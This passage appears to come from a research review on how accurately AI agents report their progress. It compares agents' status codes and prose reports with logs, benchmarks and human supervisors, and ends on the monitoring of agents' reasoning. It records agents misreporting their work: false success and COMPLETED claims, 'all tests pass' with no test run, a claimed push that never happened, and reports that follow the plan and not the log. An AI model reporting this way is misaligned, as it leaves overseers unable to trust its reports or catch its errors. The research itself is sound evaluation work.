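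A smaller model in the same pipeline scored 38 with the short list and 32 with all 70,000 codes available. The pipeline often missed abbreviations, smoking history, depression and anxiety. Motzfeldt and colleagues conclude that such systems should assist human coders rather than replace them.

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of the task, can produce large gains from little data. Yuan and colleagues raised Claude 3 Haiku's score from 40.6 to 56.9 by training it on 67 notes to write each code followed by its description. When they trained it to write codes alone, its score fell from 32.7 to zero.

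Cook and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on artificial notes, which a language model had written from templates and coding rules, to keep real patients' text out of the training data. Fine-tuning raised the model's score from 18 to 70 on further notes of the same kind, but it scored only 44 on 100 artificial charts that clinical experts had reviewed. It found 86% of the codes the experts had approved, but about two thirds of the codes it produced weren't on the approved list. Some of those may have been correct, because the experts could only approve or reject labels that an automated process had suggested. If that process had missed a condition, a correct code for it would have counted as an error.

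### Two teams, one set of notes

All these scores use one set of codes as the answer key. In *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding*, Shing, Moriarty and colleagues (2026) compared the codes that two competent teams had independently assigned to the same 110 outpatient notes. One set came from the dataset that Yuan and colleagues had built. For each note, the researchers divided the number of codes both teams used by the number that at least one team used. The average overlap was 73%.

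To find out how much of the remaining 27% was error, the researchers had two clinical coders review every code from both teams, mark each as defensible or not, and give a written reason for each rejection. The reviewers accepted 202 of the first team's 225 codes (89.8%) and 197 of the second team's 228 (86.4%). Removing the rejected codes raised the overlap only to 77%.

For one patient with constipation, the teams had no codes in common, yet an auditor found all four codes defensible. One team used a more specific code for the constipation and added one for an incomplete vaccination record. The other used the unspecified constipation code and added one for the patient's quadriplegia.

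Shing and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to style, meaning a coder's or hospital's habits about what to include and how much evidence to require. The audit only partly supports this. The reviewers judged only the codes that were present, so if one team overlooked a condition and the other coded it, they would accept the second team's code and record no error against the first. Some of the remaining 23% could therefore be omissions, which were a large part of the problem with sepsis.

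### Giving a model a coding style

The researchers then tested whether a model could adopt a style. They describe coding as

p(code | note, ψ)

which is the probability of a code given the note and the style, ψ. The official guidelines determine which codes are allowed, and the style influences the choice among them.

They broke style down into ten scales, each from 1 to 5. Six are for diagnoses and four are for procedures. On the scale for problem scope, 1 means coding only the patient's main complaint, 3 means adding the problems the doctor dealt with that day, and 5 means coding every problem in the record. Other scales cover how readily the coder infers a diagnosis from test results or drugs, how specific the codes are, and whether the coder includes the patient's other illnesses.

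A language model estimated a style by reading a sample of notes with their codes and scoring each scale. The researchers averaged the scores, turned them into written instructions, and gave those to Claude Opus 4.8 before it coded new notes from the same source. For comparison, they tried instructions with every scale set to 1 and instructions with every scale set to 5. The F1 scores for diagnoses were as follows.

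| Notes | No style | Matched style | All scales at 1 | All scales at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of outpatient conversations | 44.5 | 59.1 | 35.2 | 31.0 |
| Outpatient notes from several hospitals | 28.8 | 55.2 | 51.1 | 14.4 |
| Shared notes, first team's codes | 47.7 | 69.6 | 50.7 | 27.5 |
| Shared notes, second team's codes | 45.8 | 65.9 | 54.4 | 25.3 |
| Inpatient discharge summaries | 48.8 | 46.1 | 10.7 | 38.4 |

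A matched style raised the score on every outpatient set, by as much as 26 points, without any training. It also narrowed the gap between four ways of prompting the model, whose overall scores ranged from 39 to 49 without a style and from 52 to 56 with one. Much of the apparent difference in skill came from how many conditions, and which ones, each method coded by default.

The inpatient notes were an exception, probably because the researchers designed the scales around outpatient notes. The outpatient notes averaged 2.3 codes each, while the inpatient notes averaged 14.5 and already scored near the top of several scales. For procedures, the matched style added 5.4 points on one set and made little difference on another.

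The scales don't capture the differences that led the two teams to disagree, as Shing and colleagues acknowledge. The teams' average profiles were almost identical, so the model received nearly the same instructions for both. The gain of about 20 points on the shared notes must therefore come mainly from habits that the teams had in common and the model lacked.

Some of the gain may also come simply from coding less. On the notes from several hospitals, telling the model to code less by setting every scale to 1 recovered 22 of the 26 points. If those hospitals' coders had been leaving out conditions they should have coded, a model that learned to leave them out too would still score higher. A style estimated from past codes includes past mistakes. At a hospital that rarely codes sepsis, matching the style would mean telling the model to code it rarely too.

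Style also doesn't explain all of the model's errors. An average overlap of 73% means the two human teams would have an F1 score between 73 and 84 against each other. The model scored below 50 against either team without a style and no higher than 70 with a matched one.

### More than one defensible code

If two teams can code a note differently and both be right, a score against one team's codes can count legitimate differences in practice as mistakes. An auditor can separate the two by checking whether the record supports each code and whether the rules require any code that is missing. For severe sepsis, the clinical criteria settle both questions, so leaving out a required code is a mistake. For a patient whose constipation could take either of two codes, the guidelines may allow either. Shing and colleagues note that some habits come close to breaking the rules, such as coding a diagnosis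 that the doctor recorded only as probable, and that they measure such habits without endorsing them.

Defensible codes can still make comparisons misleading. If one hospital codes every illness a patient has and another codes only those it treated, the first will appear to have sicker patients even if neither has made a mistake. Ticket agents can differ in the same way if the rule for DONE doesn't mention tests that failed to start. One agent may code such tickets DONE because every check that ran passed, and another may code them BLOCKED because it is waiting for someone to repair the test server. A supervisor comparing the two would mistake their different readings of the rule for a difference in performance. Nobody could write a rule for every such case across 72,000 diagnosis codes, but with three codes, the supervisor can add a sentence to the code list and re-code the affected tickets.

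## Testing an agent's status codes against the true state

Developers who prepare an agent's test tickets can check the true state directly, while reviewers of hospital charts have to rely on a record. Wang and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure that covers the codes an agent sends both during a task and at the end.

### Working out the correct code first

The test used τ²-bench, a public benchmark in which an agent uses tools to help a simulated customer. An added reporting rule required the agent to end every message to the customer with one of four tags.

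| Tag | Meaning |
|---|---|
| NEEDS_INFO | The agent is still gathering information |
| READY | The agent is about to act but has changed nothing yet |
| POST_OBS | Something has changed but the task is unfinished |
| COMPLETED | No work remains |

To find the correct tag for a message, software replayed the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and read the environment's state. It checked the agent's tag only afterwards, so nobody could adjust the rule to fit what the agent had written. The state doesn't show whether the agent has enough information to act, so the scoring accepted either NEEDS_INFO or READY until the state changed.

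An answer key can contain mistakes too. In 20 of the telecom tasks, the agent is supposed to transfer the customer to a human. An early version of the key left out the transfer and counted these tasks as complete from the first message, until an audit found the error.

Ordinary conversations reach some stages more often than others, and they rarely test whether an agent knows when not to report. Wang and colleagues therefore also built StageIF, a set of 12 scripted tasks in scheduling and customer support. Each task has five fixed checkpoints. The agent should report at four of them, one for each tag, and at the fifth it should call a tool and report nothing. The script supplies all the earlier turns, so a mistake at one checkpoint can't affect the next.

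### Missing, malformed and wrong reports

Suppose a user asks an agent to move a meeting to Friday and then notify the participants. After the agent moves the meeting, the rules require it to tell the user so and add POST_OBS. StageIF checks the response in four layers and records the first one that fails.

| Check | A response that fails it |
|---|---|
| Did the agent reply when a report was due? | It sends the notifications without replying |
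| Did the reply include a report? | It writes "Next: notify participants" with no tag |
| Was the report well formed? | It leaves off the mark that closes the tag |
| Was the value correct? | It reports COMPLETED |

The main score for each stage is

adherence = reports that pass all four checks / checkpoints where a report was due

Software can immediately detect a missing or malformed status code and request another, but a correctly formatted code can still be wrong, which only a comparison with the true state will reveal.

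The first check is the most debatable, because a user may be happy for the agent to send the notifications without stopping to report. When the researchers removed the reporting rule, two of nine models still replied at only about half of the checkpoints before completion and called tools at the rest. Adding the rule lowered their reply rates by 10 to 16 percentage points. A low StageIF score therefore doesn't always mean that the agent misjudged its progress or served the user badly.

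The researchers also tested their scoring software by giving it blank reports and reports with deliberately wrong values. Every measure of success had to fall sharply, because one that stayed high would have been measuring something other than the agent's reports. Anyone who writes a checker for ticket codes can run the same test in a few minutes.

### Accuracy at each stage

Eleven models attempted all the telecom tasks in τ²-bench. Four almost never included the tag, and the other seven included it in at least 93.2% of the messages that needed it. Accuracy among the models that did report depended heavily on the stage of the task.

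| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |

The results in the rows for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra do not count a formatting fault as an error, though the strict scoring did. Claude Opus 5's results were similar to those of the newer models, at 94.7% mid-task and 63.6% after completion.

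Mid-task errors usually understated progress. In the five models that did worst mid-task, 82% to 90% of the well-formed wrong tags named a stage before the first change, and the rest were premature COMPLETED tags. Understatement can still do damage. If an agent reports READY after it has already altered a customer's account, a supervisor might cancel the job, believing there is nothing to undo.

After completion, the newer models also mistakenly reported earlier stages, but some of these errors may reflect a different reading of COMPLETED. GPT-6 Astra never used the tag in 18 messages after it had transferred a customer to a human, or in 42 others before the customer had confirmed that the problem was gone. The remaining 75 messages came after a confirmation, and it tagged 65 of them correctly. This split is rough because a keyword search identified the confirmations. Waiting for the customer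 to confirm is sensible, and the definition of COMPLETED didn't mention it. The model's tags and the answer key may therefore reflect different but defensible rules, as with the two teams of clinical coders.

In StageIF, six of seven models did significantly worse before completion than after it, by 29 to 89 points. One small Qwen model followed the rules at 97% of the checkpoints after completion and 8% of those before it. Most of these failures were missing tags or tool calls in place of replies. Wrong values made up at most 13.6% of responses at any stage, whereas in τ²-bench they accounted for nearly all the mid-task errors of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5.

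Most models also repeated their status tag when no new report was due. When the user said thanks after the final report, seven of nine models repeated the tag at least 90% of the time. A dashboard that counted COMPLETED tags instead of tasks would count those jobs twice.

These percentages may not be fixed properties of the models. Stage, conversation length and available tools all change together as a task proceeds, so the results can't show which of them causes the errors. StageIF repeats 12 scenarios many times, which gives much less information than using a different task for each run. Claude Opus 5 scored 98.8% after completion in StageIF, far above its τ²-bench result. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash ran at their lowest reasoning settings and Claude Opus 5 ran with reasoning off, so they might do better in normal use.

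### A perfect score that the parser recorded as zero

GPT-6 Astra got 0% at every stage under the original scoring. It had wrapped every reply in JSON, and the parser, which extracts the tag, accepted a tag only at the end of a message. When Wang and colleagues removed the wrapper and reran the same parser, Astra's mid-task score rose to 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol had wrapped about a third of its replies, and its mid-task score rose from 28.6% to 42.3%.

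Both scores are useful, but they measure different things. If the software that receives the tags can't read JSON, it can't use GPT-6 Astra's reports, however accurate they are. But someone who saw only the zero might conclude that the model couldn't track its own progress, and might spend weeks retraining it when a few lines of code would fix the problem.

StageIF had a similar fault at first. Its JSON parser required the tag to be on a separate line and its XML parser did not, which made one format look worse than the other. A tester can avoid these mistakes by reading some of the rejected replies before trusting a low score. Constrained decoding would also keep the tag in the expected format.

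### Reminders, hints and reasoning

The models may have identified the stage but failed to report it, or they may have been unable to identify it. The researchers tested several simple remedies in StageIF, but none removed the gap between the earlier stages and completion.

In one test, the prompt stated the true stage, so the model only had to copy it. For the six models with a significant gap, even the most optimistic estimate of the benefit was at most a sixth of the gap. A reminder just before the reply helped somewhat with forgetting. At the two checkpoints where the agent could have acted, the reminder cut the share of responses with missing tags from 25.4% to 16.6%. The share that made tool calls instead of reporting barely changed, from 48.1% to 49.7%.

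Turning on reasoning changed four models' scores before completion by between −12.5 and +7.5 points, which is small compared with the gaps of 52 to 88 points. One of these models omitted fewer tags but more often called tools instead of reporting, so it did little better.

Models complied 99.0% of the time when they had to add a marker only to their final reply, but only 57.4% of the time when they had to add a tag at every stage. This is a further reason to ask the ticket agent for a single code at the end. The surrounding program can track progress from the tool calls.

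Asking the agent again can recover a missing report but may not correct a wrong one. In 2,654 cases, the researchers asked for the current stage in a separate request, and the models answered correctly 98.1% of the time. However, the right answer was always NEEDS_INFO, so a model that gave that answer every time would have scored 100%. In another test, six models had wrongly reported COMPLETED halfway through a task. When asked again, they repeated COMPLETED in all 820 cases. Removing the earlier tag from the conversation before asking again helped in at most 0.6% of cases for any model. A second answer from the same agent is therefore weak evidence that the first was right.

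### False completion without any change in progress

The context can change the status code an agent reports even when the task stays the same. In one StageIF experiment, the agent had finished the first of two steps. The researchers then removed the tool for the second step and added a note that another system would handle that step. Across nine models, the share of responses that falsely reported COMPLETED rose from 6.2% to 64.4%.

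Part of the increase came from models reporting more often. They included a tag in 30.7% of responses before the change and 75.8% after it. But 85% of the tags they wrote after the change were COMPLETED, although the second step was still outstanding.

Wang and colleagues point out that a model may have taken COMPLETED to mean that it had no more work of its own to do. If so, it understood the situation but used the tag differently from the answer key. A follow-up with eight models varied the tool and the note separately, and each tended to make false reports of completion more common.

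The same thing could easily happen in an organisation that divides work between agents. If one agent fixes a ticket and another is supposed to test it, the first may report DONE as soon as its part is over. A supervisor would then see a ticket marked DONE that nobody had tested. A separate code such as HANDED_OVER would let the first agent report its status accurately, and the program could reserve DONE for tickets that both agents had finished.

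### Letting codes control the work

Wang and colleagues measured the harm caused when software acts on wrong and missing codes. They had eight models carry out each of 12 tasks six times under each stopping rule (576 runs per rule). An automated check of the environment's state determined whether each run succeeded.

| Rule | Tasks completed | Stopped for a missing tag | Stopped by a false COMPLETED | Stalled |
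|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every reply needs a tag, and COMPLETED ends the run | 40.8% | 22.7% | 1.6% | 33.3% |
| No tags; a reply without a tool call returns control to the user | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 45.5% |
| The program reads the task state and tells the agent to continue | 81.1% | 0% | 0% | 18.6% |

A run stalled when the agent handed control back to a user who had nothing to add. The task completion rate was 13.0 points lower with tags than without them (95% confidence interval 7.1 to 19.4). Missing tags stopped far more runs than wrong tags did.

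Some of that difference may come from the reporting instructions, which only the agents with tags received. The effect also varied between models. Two models accounted for 110 of the 131 runs that ended because of a missing tag. One of them completed 2 of 72 tasks with tags and 51 of 72 without, while another model did 25 points better with tags. The rule was also unusually harsh, since it ended the run at the first missing tag instead of asking for a replacement.

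The 81.1% result depended on the wording of the program's message as well as on who decided when to stop. The message told the agent to use default values for any missing details, as the simulated user's messages did under the other two rules. Without that instruction, success under the third rule fell to 40.8%, no better than with tags.

If the ticket agent returns no code, the program should ask again or request a human review, and it should keep the ticket open in the meantime. It should close the ticket only after checking the change and the test results itself.

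### How often a success code is false

Other researchers have tested the status codes that agents give when they stop. The share of failed runs that an agent reported as successes is very different from the share of its success reports that were false. Someone reading a dashboard of DONE codes needs the second figure.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed runs from AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in apps for email, payments and shopping. Each agent could write "success" or "fail" to a database when it finished, and software tested the result separately. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" 2,602 times and never wrote "fail", so their status codes gave no information about the outcome. The other two designs used both values, but they reported success in 75.8% of the failed runs that had a status, and about 71% of their success codes were false.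 The models, such as GPT-4o, are now old.

The robotics benchmark *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had agents control a pair of simulated robot arms and end each attempt by declaring success true or false. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), also a robotics benchmark, gave agents 30 tasks, such as inserting a graphics card, and let them declare each one complete or give up.

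| Test | Model | Failed runs reported as successes | Success reports that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani | Four older models | 75.8% | 71% |
| Lyu and colleagues | Claude Opus 5, in two agent programs | 34.2% and 26.8% | 27% and 27% |
| Lyu and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 15.0% | 5% |
| Bai and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.1% | 26.0% |
| Bai and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 70.9% | 21.8% |

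Claude Opus 5.5 reported success in most of its failures, but about three in four of its success reports were true because it succeeded at most of the tasks. If it kept reporting this way on harder tasks, many more of its success reports would be false.

GPT-6 Astra's two results are hard to reconcile, because it could report failure in both benchmarks and ran in the same agent program, Codex. The tasks and interfaces did differ, and the 15.0% comes from only 3 of 20 failures. The model may also have been more careful when it had to choose between true and false at the end than when it had a separate option to give up, but neither benchmark tested this.

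The model's robotics results also seem to conflict with its reluctance to report COMPLETED in τ²-bench, possibly because the telecom customer could confirm whether the fix had worked, while in the robot tasks there was nobody to ask. Consistent with this, Advani found that across eight models in τ²-bench, agents falsely told customers the work was complete in nearly half of the failed airline and retail tasks, but in only 3% of the failed telecom tasks. Because telecom was the only area in which customers could check the result themselves, other differences between the tasks may explain the gap.

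Admissions of failure were much more reliable than claims of success. In AppWorld, all 454 "fail" codes came from runs that had failed. In the attempts by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 that Lyu and colleagues analysed, agents reported failure after only 2 of 126 successes. Coding agents' written reports in *AgentSWE* (2026) showed the same asymmetry, as all nine reports that the record contradicted had claimed completion. A supervisor with limited time should therefore check DONE codes before BLOCKED ones.

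Runs that end without a status code need their own count. When Claude Opus 5 ran in the program Claude Code, it gave no verdict in 18 of its 41 failures, each time because it had reached a limit on time or tool calls. A dashboard that left those runs out would make the agent look more successful than it was.

### Evidence that agents had but did not use

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, placed agents in simulated houses and required them to end each task with a status such as success, fail, on or off. In the ten models they examined most closely, 65% to 88% of false success reports came when the agent had made no progress towards the goal. The model may have misjudged the situation, or it may use "success" as its ordinary way of stopping.

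Completing a task and reporting it correctly were separate skills. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B each reached the goal in about 40% of the tasks, but Doubao-Seed-1.8 also reported it correctly in 37.1% of the tasks and InternVL3.5-38B in only 17.4%. InternVL3.5-38B often kept moving around the house after succeeding, until it ran out of steps. Telling agents when their path was blocked or an object was out of reach didn't always help. It reduced Claude Sonnet 4's false reports by 23 points but increased its correct reports by less than one point.

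Other agents had already received evidence that their reports were false. Bai and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra's last camera images to the same model in a new conversation, and it recognised 80.9% of the false claims of success as false. The agent had made 92.1% of its false claims without looking again first. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) examines 21 false completion reports by agents that had to put a file in a certain place. In six cases the agent had checked the location and found nothing there, but still reported completion. In four others it had read the total for the parent folder and mistaken that for the file.

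These results suggest that a fresh look at the evidence can catch errors the original agent misses, but the reviewer needs evidence of the true state. Advani gave five language models the transcripts of customer-service runs and asked whether the agent had succeeded. The best model ranked a false success as more suspicious than a real one only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models tended to believe confident closing messages, even when they had the full task specification. They were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

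### Checking a completion code before accepting it

Software sometimes treats an agent's report as a check. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) gives the example of a program that accepts any output containing the words "tests: pass". The program confirms only that the agent wrote those words, not that any test ran. *Bounded Loops* (2026) proposes leaving the decision to a check that the agent can't alter, and adds that developers must still measure how often the check accepts unfinished work.

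*Coati* (2026) tests a system for agents that operate phone apps, with and without such a check. Without the check, 9 of the 112 tasks that the agent declared complete were unfinished (8.0%). With it, 16 of 299 were unfinished (5.4%), a difference small enough to be chance. The check also rejected 61 claims of completion. The agent went on to finish 40 of those tasks and reported failure on the other 21.

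The check's accuracy depended on what was visible on the screen. In one run, an agent had to hide every listing marked as sold. It hid one of six and claimed to have finished, and the check accepted the claim because the other five were further down the page. In another, the agent did the work correctly, but the check rejected the result three times because no single screen could show all six items. With a log of each change, the check could have judged both runs correctly.

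Two of 116 checks in an earlier trial timed out, and the system reported those tasks as done. It now labels such tasks unverified. The ticket program needs the same distinction, because otherwise a DONE code that has passed a check would look the same on the dashboard as one that hasn't been checked yet.

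## Comparing codes with prose reports, logs and written reasoning

To judge what it loses by replacing its agents' free-text reports with codes, an organisation needs to know how much a reader can learn from those reports and how much more the logs and written reasoning would add. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, measured both amounts by giving the same reader different parts of an agent's record and asking the same questions each time.

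### One reader, different parts of the record

The researchers work at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, and call their test CTXGAP. It uses 37 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real software faults with hidden tests that check whether a repair works. An agent worked on each fault in four stages. It investigated without changing any code, wrote a fix, ran tests and reported the results, and then assessed the remaining risk. The researchers saved the record after each stage, which gave them 148 checkpoints.

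At each checkpoint, a language model listed facts that the record supported, such as a failed command or an approach the agent dropped. It turned a sample of these facts into questions with reference answers. A reader then answered each question from one part of the record, and a judge gave full, half or no credit. The researchers kept 4,799 of the 4,855 questions and discarded the other 56, either because the reader got no credit even with the full record or because the task description alone was enough to answer them.

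| What the reader saw | Average length (characters) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Latest report | 2,565 | 23.9% |
| All reports so far | 6,564 | 52.0% |
| Terminal history | 25,477 | 73.6% |
| Full record without the reasoning | 107,388 | 89.0% |
| Full record | 167,389 | 92.7% |

The terminal history is what a person could see by scrolling back through the agent's window, where the software shortens long outputs. It closed about half of the gap between the reports and the full record. Reading the full record would close the rest, but would take a person nearly two hours per task, assuming six characters a word and 250 words a minute.

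When the researchers put the questions to the agents themselves, the agents scored 93.6%. The agents could therefore supply most of the missing facts on request, but a supervisor unaware of a problem won't know to ask about it.

The gap remained in the 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed the final fix. At the last checkpoint of those tasks, the reader scored 57.1% from the reports and 91.9% from the full record, even though the agent had just assessed the remaining risk. In one task involving the web framework Django, the agent had worked out that some users who changed their password would get a server error on their other devices instead of a normal logout, but it never conveyed this in its reports.

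In another task, the agent reverted its own changes to run a comparison, and the command crashed before any test started. The agent then restored the changes and ran the comparison again. The reports gave only the final results. Not every omission is a fault in a report, because a supervisor might not need to know about a failure that the agent has already fixed.

Reports conveyed failed attempts less well than any other kind of fact. On questions about failed attempts, the agents' own answers scored 82 points higher than answers based on the reports, compared with 29 points higher on questions about risks. This may be because the researchers asked for an assessment of risk but not for a list of failed attempts.

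The reports mentioned many of the facts behind the gap, but in too little detail. For example, one report mentioned a test with a fake database program but left out that the agent had written two scripts with different purposes. Two people examined 195 of the facts behind the gap, and their judgements imply that facts mentioned in too little detail made up 55% to 59% of the gap. Adding a bare mention of a fact to the reports didn't improve the reader's answers. Adding evidence from the record raised scores by 18.9 points more than adding a mention did, though the researchers could see the reference answers when they chose that evidence.

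Several checks suggest that the gap is real, though its size depends on the tasks and questions. Across three agent programs, it ranged from 39.0 to 49.0 points. The main study used one model, HY4-preview, to write the questions, answer them and do most of the grading. When a DeepSeek model did all of these steps instead, the gap was 39.8 points, close to the original 40.7. Two people graded a sample of the answers and found almost the same gap as the model did.

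Some questions asked for exact file names or commands, which a supervisor may not need. But the gap was still 36.9 points on questions that two models judged free of such details, and 36.1 points on questions that both judged relevant to a supervisor's decisions. The 37 tasks were also easier than the larger collection they came from, and the gap on another 39 tasks was 46.2 points.

### Reports with required contents

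A supervisor could respond to these gaps by telling the agent what to include. Xu and colleagues tested this on 30 tasks by adding a summary to the existing reports, and they tried three kinds. The free summary described current progress, the structured summary followed a fixed outline, and the targeted summary had to cover failures, facts, progress and the state of the environment. The researchers had chosen these four categories from other tasks, and the model that wrote the summaries didn't see the questions.

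They looked separately at facts that a reader could not infer from the existing reports.

| Added to the existing reports | Typical length (characters) | Facts missing from the reports | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.7% | 51.2% |
| Free summary | 1,573 | 3.1% | 51.8% |
| Targeted summary with a length limit | 1,461 | 11.0% | 56.4% |
| Structured summary | 3,184 | 28.1% | 59.7% |
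| Targeted summary | 5,694 | 60.2% | 68.6% |

The free summary recovered almost none of the missing facts, presumably because it repeated what the reports already contained. The targeted summary recovered far more, but it was more than three times as long. When limited to about the length of the free summary, it recovered only 11.0% of the missing facts, still significantly more than the free summary.

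A second experiment controlled for total length by having a model with access to the full record rewrite all the reports at about their original length, once freely and once with the target categories. The original reports scored 67.2% on this selection of checkpoints, the free rewrite 75.5% and the targeted rewrite 75.7%. The 0.2-point difference between the rewrites could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.5 to 1.8), so the categories gave little or no advantage here.

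The categories could help more in the first experiment than in the second. In the first, the existing reports stayed in place, so a summary was most useful when it added what they lacked, and the categories directed it to those facts. The most striking result also counted only the missing facts. In the second, the free rewrite could drop repetition and use the whole length for whatever the record showed to be important. The score covered every question, including those the original reports had already answered. When total length is fixed, describing a failed attempt leaves less room for other facts, so improving the score on one question can lower it on another.

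A further test fits this explanation. When the added summaries were the same length and the score covered all questions, the targeted summary scored 2.4 points higher, a small but statistically significant difference.

All of these structured reports contained sentences, so their results aren't evidence for bare codes. Under a heading for failures, an agent can write which command crashed and what it did next, but it can't give either detail with a code such as DONE. Xu and colleagues didn't test codes, but a reader who had only DONE, BLOCKED or OTHER could hardly answer questions about two particular scripts or a fault that affects some users after a password change. In the ticket example, the three codes convey about one bit of information per ticket.

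The results support attaching required fields to a code. The ticket agent could report DONE and then fill in three short fields for checks it disabled or skipped, attempts that failed, and anything it did not verify. It should write "none" where a field doesn't apply. When a prose report doesn't mention disabled checks, a supervisor can't tell whether there were none or the agent left them out. An explicit "none" is a claim that software can compare with the test settings. The fields should also require details, since a bare mention helped the reader so little in CTXGAP.

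### How much of the action log appears in a report

Agents in everyday use report even less of what they did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 coding sessions that developers had recorded in their own projects. It compared each agent's final message with the log of its tool calls, which the surrounding program writes without the agent's involvement. On average, the message referred to 9.4% of the actions in the log.

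They also gave a model each final message and asked it to reconstruct how many times the agent had taken each type of action, such as reading a file or running a command. The reconstructions had an average F1 score of 0.20 and a median of 0.14.

Both figures mostly reflect how short the messages were. A typical session had 59 actions, while a typical message made four claims, and the matching procedure linked each claim to at most one action. Such a message could cover 7% of the log at best. A reader who correctly listed four actions out of 59 would have an F1 score of

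2 × 4 / (4 + 59) = 0.13

which is close to the median. Nobody would want a report that mentioned every file the agent opened, and sessions whose code a developer later changed or removed had only slightly less complete reports than the others. Coverage of the log is therefore a poor measure of a report's quality. CTXGAP's questions about particular facts come closer to what a supervisor needs.

More worryingly, some of the claims were false. About a third of the claims described an outcome, such as "all tests pass". One agent that reported this had searched through test files but never run a test. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to a shared server, but the log contained no such command. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't estimate how common these false claims are, because the model they used to check claims was too lenient. In a sample of 99 claims, it accepted 67%, while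 a human coder who read the same logs accepted 36%.

A DONE code is also a claim about an outcome, and it has the same weakness. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend linking each outcome claim to the action that verified it and marking any claim without one. For the ticket agent, the program could attach the log entry for the last test run to every DONE code and flag tickets with no test run.

Reports were also biased towards the agent's plan. On average, agents did not carry out 28% of their planned steps. When an agent followed its plan, its report matched the sequence of actions in the log. The further it departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log (a rank correlation of 0.55). The comparison is coarse because it uses six broad types of action and reports with only a few claims, and it covers only sessions with a recognisable plan. Still, a supervisor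 who sees that the plan and the report agree may take this as confirmation that the agent followed the plan, even when the log records different actions.

### What people notice

The reader in CTXGAP was a model that processed everything it received. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a person may skim the same terminal history. The 73.6% figure therefore doesn't describe what a human supervisor would learn from it.

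In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed 36 people who each supervised a coding agent through six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that the supplied checks exposed in two, and had a defect but passed the checks in the other two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it with their own examples and question the agent.

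They fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most had made some effort to check, but their checks were often incomplete.

| Step reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond running the supplied checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
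| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without following these steps in order. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example would not. Someone who asked the agent to "check the code" had done some checking but had not thought about what might be wrong.

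A pass from the supplied checks, much like a DONE code, is a single value that can be accurate and still leave out the problem. Here the people who received it also had the complete source code, and most still missed the defect. Keeping the full record is therefore not enough if supervisors don't know which part to examine. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that software could show what a passing check establishes and which requirements remain untested. A ticket dashboard could do this by listing beside each DONE code the tests that ran and the requirements they didn't cover.

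Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though each group had only six or seven people. Success varied from 8% to 75% between tasks, so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. The participants worked on short exercises with nothing at stake, and several said they would check important work more carefully.

A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task whose checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive. If the pattern holds more widely, a long run of true DONE codes would leave a supervisor poorly prepared for the first false one.

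Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite three user studies in which people found plain logs of an agent's actions cumbersome to check. Better tools for reading logs may not solve this, because an interface designed to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

There is also little evidence on whether fuller reports lead to better decisions. Xu and colleagues had a model act as supervisor and write the agent's next instruction. The instruction changed in 72% of cases when the model received a fact that the reports had omitted, and in 53% when it received one they already contained. But only one of the seven changed instructions that the researchers inspected was clearly about the new fact.

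### What written reasoning adds

In CTXGAP, the agent's reasoning made up more than a third of the full record but raised the reader's score by only 3.7 points. An agent's actions and their results are enough to answer most questions about what it did.

Overseers also want to know why an agent acted as it did. If the ticket agent switches off a check, the log shows the same edit whether it did so because the check was broken or to get past it. The agent's written reasoning may show why. This helps explain why monitors did so much better in OpenAI's 2025 experiments when they could read the reasoning.

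Language models now commonly monitor AI agents by reviewing the agents' actions, their reasoning or both, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

Researchers can measure the value of each source by changing something that affects the agent and testing whether a monitor detects the influence. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) does this with three monitors, which see only the reasoning, only the actions, or all messages. The score for each is

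monitorability = share of successful runs that the monitor attributes to the change / smallest share that the change must have caused

with a maximum of 1. Suppose that a model solves 40% of a set of problems unaided and 80% when the prompt contains a hint. At least half of its successes with the hint must then depend on it. If the monitor attributes 30% of those successes to the hint, the score is 0.30 / 0.50, or 0.6. A monitor that blamed the hint every time would score 1, so researchers also need to count false alarms.

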